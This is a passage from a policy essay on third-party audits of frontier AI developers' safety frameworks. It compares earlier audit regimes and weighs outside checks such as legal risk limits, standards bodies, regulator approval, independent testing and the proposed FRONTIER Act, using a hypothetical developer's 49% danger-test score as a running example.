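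KPMG notes that the Commission's investigations still limit auditors' overall conclusions. An auditor may sensibly hesitate to say that a platform has complied with a duty while the Commission is deciding whether the platform has breached it. But audits may therefore be least informative about the duties that worry the regulator most.

The DSA Observatory questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. However, Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national authorities spent a year studying the first risk assessments and audits to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks. Using audits this way helps officials learn about the industry, but it is different from making a platform correct what its auditor criticised.

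*5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the reports "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" and describes a tool that lets AI assistants search them. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties. OpenAI will be one of the next companies to publish such reports, and its auditors will have to work with the same undefined terms.

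### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases, the company kept some control over the criteria even after outsiders had written rules. A data centre no longer writes its own security objectives, but it chooses which subjects and services the auditor examines. Facebook designs most of the safeguards in the ten-part programme it is required to run. A platform audited under the DSA can supply a definition of a word in the law. Each of these choices gives the company much less control than writing the whole standard would, but could still change the result of an audit.

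The company also chose and paid the auditor in every case. Only Facebook needed a regulator's approval for its choice. X's change of auditor shows why such approval might matter, although PwC had the FTC's approval when it gave Facebook a clean report in 2017.

The cases differ in what led to better rules. The accountants' professional body replaced SAS 70 because firms were using it for purposes it was not meant for. The FTC rewrote Facebook's order only after a scandal, although PwC had reported a weakness in 2013 and the FTC had questioned the scope of the assessments in 2015. European legislators set duties before the first audit, but left auditors and platforms to work out what some of those duties meant.

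A customer who dislikes a data centre's SOC 2 report can also switch to another data centre, but Facebook's users saw heavily redacted assessments, and the people whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained could not have protected themselves by reading one.

The Illinois AI law most resembles Facebook's 2012 order, because it specifies the topics a company must address but lets the company write the rules. It improves on that order by requiring AI developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, which the device-maker case shows to be useful. In Facebook's case, outsiders learned from a 2018 letter to a senator how the company had replaced its control.

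## What outside anchors does such an audit need?

The hypothetical developer chose the danger test, set the limit at 50% and decided how to run it, so its auditor can confirm only that the developer kept to its own choices. An outside anchor is any part of an audit's criteria, or of their interpretation, that the audited company does not control. The table lists six candidates.

| Anchor | Weakness it addresses | Who could supply it | Main cost |
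|---|---|---|---|
| A legal limit on risk | The company can promise too little | A legislature or an agency | A badly placed limit blocks useful models or allows dangerous ones |
| Criteria from a standards body | Companies use different tests, so readers can't compare results | A professional or technical body | Slow drafting, and rules that go out of date |
| Approval of each framework | Nobody has to judge a framework before it takes effect | A regulator | Expert staff, and delay |
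| A duty to report inadequate criteria | The auditor can keep quiet about a weak rule | The auditor | Longer audits and more disputes with clients |
| Independent tests | The company produces the evidence | Research groups or government testers | Money, and access to secrets |
| Rulings on disputed wording | The company interprets its own rules | An agency or arbitrators | Later releases |

### A legal limit on risk

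A legal limit would stop a developer from passing its audit by promising very little. It would also reduce the incentive to make weak promises, because no developer could save money by setting a weaker limit than the law requires.

A law or regulator can limit the risk itself and leave the company to show that its precautions are sufficient. This addresses the usual objection that a legislature would probably choose the wrong number and fail to update it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, expects accidents at a nuclear site to pose a yearly risk of death below 1 in 10,000 to any person outside it, and its objective is 1 in a million. Nuclear engineers can estimate such risks partly from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable records, so a similar target for them would currently rest on guesswork.

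The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a legal standard without a numerical threshold. Outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Sponsors led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

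With this standard, an outsider could call a framework inadequate even if the developer had followed it perfectly. But a developer could justify more danger by predicting more benefits. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. No current test can distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance. The people who would suffer might also get few of the benefits.

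The bill would also direct a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Those requirements could be more precise than the statute. Officials who couldn't agree whether a limit should be 30% or 50% might still agree that 80% was too high, or that every limit needs a margin at least as large as the test's sampling error. Some developers would treat the minimum as their target, but the weakest frameworks would have to improve.

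### Criteria from a standards body

Brundage and colleagues find that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, adds that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare.

A standards body could specify how to choose the questions, how many attempts a model gets at each one, and whether testers switch off its safeguards first. Readers could then compare our developer's 49% with a rival's 20%. The body would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

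Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which testers record their questions, measures and pass mark before seeing any results. An auditor could then check that the developer had reported the test it registered, which could stop developers from repeating a test until they like the result. Suppose a model must score under 50% to pass, and it would answer 52% of all possible questions correctly. It has about a one in four chance of passing on a single set of 200 questions. If the developer could draw five fresh sets and report only the lowest score, the chance of passing would rise to about 78%.

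Standards can take years to update, while AI can change within months. Developers may also train their models to do well on a published test without making them safer. Brundage and colleagues argue that standards should set lasting goals and let the methods change. They also want test questions to stay private, and developers to promise not to train on them.

One proposal is to create a non-profit that would write and enforce standards for the auditors themselves. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would inspect auditors, sometimes by having a second firm repeat an audit, and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay its staff more than government salaries. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant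 share of the seats on its board, which should make it harder for either industry to write lenient rules for itself.

### Approval before a framework takes effect

In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil platform writes its own safety case but may not start work until a regulator accepts it. The government introduced this system in 1992, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has controlled the risks. It must also follow the safety case, and independent specialists check the safety-critical equipment. British nuclear operators also write safety cases, and their regulator can withhold permission for important steps such as starting a reactor.

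These operators supply the detailed knowledge, as companies would under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but they can't decide alone that their plans are good enough. The law also gives the regulator a test to apply. Operators must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means adding a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the same test, our developer would have to explain why it couldn't work to a limit of 30%, not just give some reason for choosing 50%.

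Approval can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had helped write the aircraft's safety case, and the responsible officials had accepted it. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would stop assuming that the system was safe.

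A regulator of frontier AI would be at least as likely to make this mistake, because it would have less experience of failures. It could still catch bad reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists errors that reviewers look for in developers' safety arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. An official could notice that error without knowing the right limit for a weapons test.

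Requiring approval for every change would also slow down improvements. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by letting developers tighten a rule immediately and requiring approval only to loosen one. With this arrangement, the developer whose model scored 52% could not raise its limit to 55% on the day of release.

### A duty to report inadequate criteria

An auditor who follows ISAE 3000 must already refuse the work or qualify its conclusion if the criteria would mislead readers. But the developer can hire another firm, and the public may never hear about the refusal. A law could require the auditor to send its objections to a regulator or publish them.

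Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors set their own criteria and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. The auditor of the 49% score could then ask whether the model gives real help to someone building a weapon, and report the answer even if the developer's framework didn't cover that question.

If an auditor set the risk limit itself, a private firm would be deciding how much danger the public should accept. Two auditors might also choose different limits, and developers would prefer the more lenient one.

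In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a way to control such firms. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could lose their licences if the companies they supervised missed the targets. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market.

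The FRONTIER Act adopts much of this idea. Its "independent verification organisations" would need a federal licence, and each applicant would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

The bill separates compliance from adequacy. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

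The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was enough. If the verifier later learned that a favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to say so. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

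A verifier could therefore report that our developer's limit should be 30%, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to adopt that recommendation. The bill would penalise a developer that failed to respond, and it lets the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such rules, the developer could respond and still keep its 50% limit, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

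Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises it because it would license organisations to judge frameworks instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods while working to one public standard. Industry has been less enthusiastic. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the July bill.

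Competition could also make verifiers lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier might keep its licence for decades. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues explain that auditors may need some protection because firms much smaller than their clients might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. With lawsuits largely ruled out, the government would have to catch careless verifiers itself, and the bill would let it order extra assessments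 to reproduce a verifier's findings.

### Independent tests of models and safeguards

A developer's auditor usually starts from test results that the developer produced. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways in which outsiders can help with testing:

- They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design or examining the reasoning that led to a release.
- They can test the model with methods of their own, including attempts to defeat its safeguards.
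- They can add to the developer's staff, for example when a biologist designs a test that the company lacks the expertise to write.

Rerunning the danger test would catch a miscount. The forum recommends doing this for results close to a limit, such as a score of 49%. A design review could show whether the 200 questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Tests that outsiders design are the strongest anchor, because the developer controls neither the questions nor the method. A new test with 2,000 questions would also reduce the margin of error from about seven percentage points to about two.

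The forum points out that such work is expensive and that few people combine skill in testing models with knowledge of weapons. Testers may also be unable to get the same model the developer tested. The forum recommends giving testers "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want deep access, including to versions of a model without its safeguards. The forum represents the companies that outsiders would test, but its concern about secrets is reasonable, since a leak could help thieves as well as competitors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using secure hardware to protect both the company's model and the tester's questions, though only on small systems that the public doesn't use.

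Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels show how the conclusions an auditor can draw depend on money and access.

| Level | Rough cost | A conclusion the auditor could reach | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Staff who ignore the written procedures, and any deliberate concealment |
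| 2 (moderate) | $1 million or more | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
| 4 (very high) | Several million dollars a year | The company obeyed agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

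The authors recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Cost is a weak reason to stop at the first level, because a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that needs one in Illinois. The shortage of qualified people is a better reason. In January 2026 the authors thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

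A higher level makes the auditor surer that a company kept its rule, but does nothing to make a lax rule stricter.

### Rulings on disputed wording

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody outside the company had the authority to decide what its disputed rule on safeguards meant.

Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration when a company and its auditor disagree about findings or redactions, and independent mediation when they disagree about access. A similar panel could rule on what a framework means. In the United States, a taxpayer planning an unusual transaction can similarly ask the Internal Revenue Service how tax law applies to it, and the agency publishes its answers with identifying details removed.

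Our developer's rule needs this kind of interpretation too, because it doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets at each question. If the model scores 49% with one attempt and 61% with five, the developer will prefer to read the rule as allowing one attempt. A panel that considered the question before the release would have no past investment to protect, and could ask which reading better matches what an attacker would do.

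Developers would object that a panel could hold up a release for months over a minor point. A short deadline would reduce the delay, and published rulings would spare other developers from asking the same question. Some developers might avoid the panel by writing rules that are clear but lax. A ruling can't fix lax rules, because it settles only what the developer promised.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

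A strict limit set from outside the company does little good if the auditor misreports the result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the government set fixed limits on factory pollution, and many factories had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 240 of 473 factories to stay under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accuracy.

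Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the limit.

These figures imply that of every 100 factories, 93 got clean reports, and at least 52 of those reports were false. A regulator would have given a factory a 41% chance of complying before reading a clean report, and at most a 44% chance after.

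Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so their honesty depended on the arrangement. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show which one mattered most. Copying all of them for frontier AI would be difficult. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many audit firms, while frontier AI has about a dozen large developers and few qualified auditors, some of whom will have worked for the companies they would examine. But a state could collect fees from developers and pay the auditors itself, or choose the auditor from a short list. It could also have a second team repeat a sample of each auditor's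 tests.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government order extra assessments, which are somewhat like the repeat measurements. It would also require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

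Brundage and colleagues would ban payment by the audited company only at the third assurance level and above, though they prefer to move away from it generally and wanted progress by the end of 2026. They also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from one client. A specialist AI auditor would find it hard to stay below that level because it has so few possible clients.

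### What each anchor adds to the 49% report

Readers of the current report on our developer learn that the model scored 49% and that the company kept its rule. The table shows what an auditor could add with each anchor.

| Anchor | What the report could add | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A legal limit of 30% | The release was unlawful, although the company kept its own rule | Whether 30% is low enough |
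| A standard test | Rivals' models scored between 20% and 35% under the same conditions | Whether any of these scores tracks real harm |
| Approval | A regulator accepted the reasons for the 50% limit before the company tested the model | Whether the regulator understood the danger |
| A duty to report | The auditor considers the limit too high, and explains why | Whether another auditor would agree |
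| Independent tests | Outside testers got a similar score on new questions, but defeated the safeguards in two days | What a more skilled attacker could do |
| A ruling on wording | The rule allows five attempts at each question, so the model's score is 61% and the company broke it | Whether 50% is the right limit |

The state official who wanted to know whether the model could help someone kill people would learn most from the independent tests and the auditor's opinion of the limit. A rival developer would learn more from the standard test, because it could compare the 49% with its own results.

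The legal limit is the only anchor in the table that would make the 49% release unlawful regardless of what the company had promised. It would also give the developer a stronger incentive to seek a favorable measurement. If the developer still chose and paid its auditor, and nobody repeated the test, a model that exceeded a legal limit of 30% might be reported as scoring 29%.
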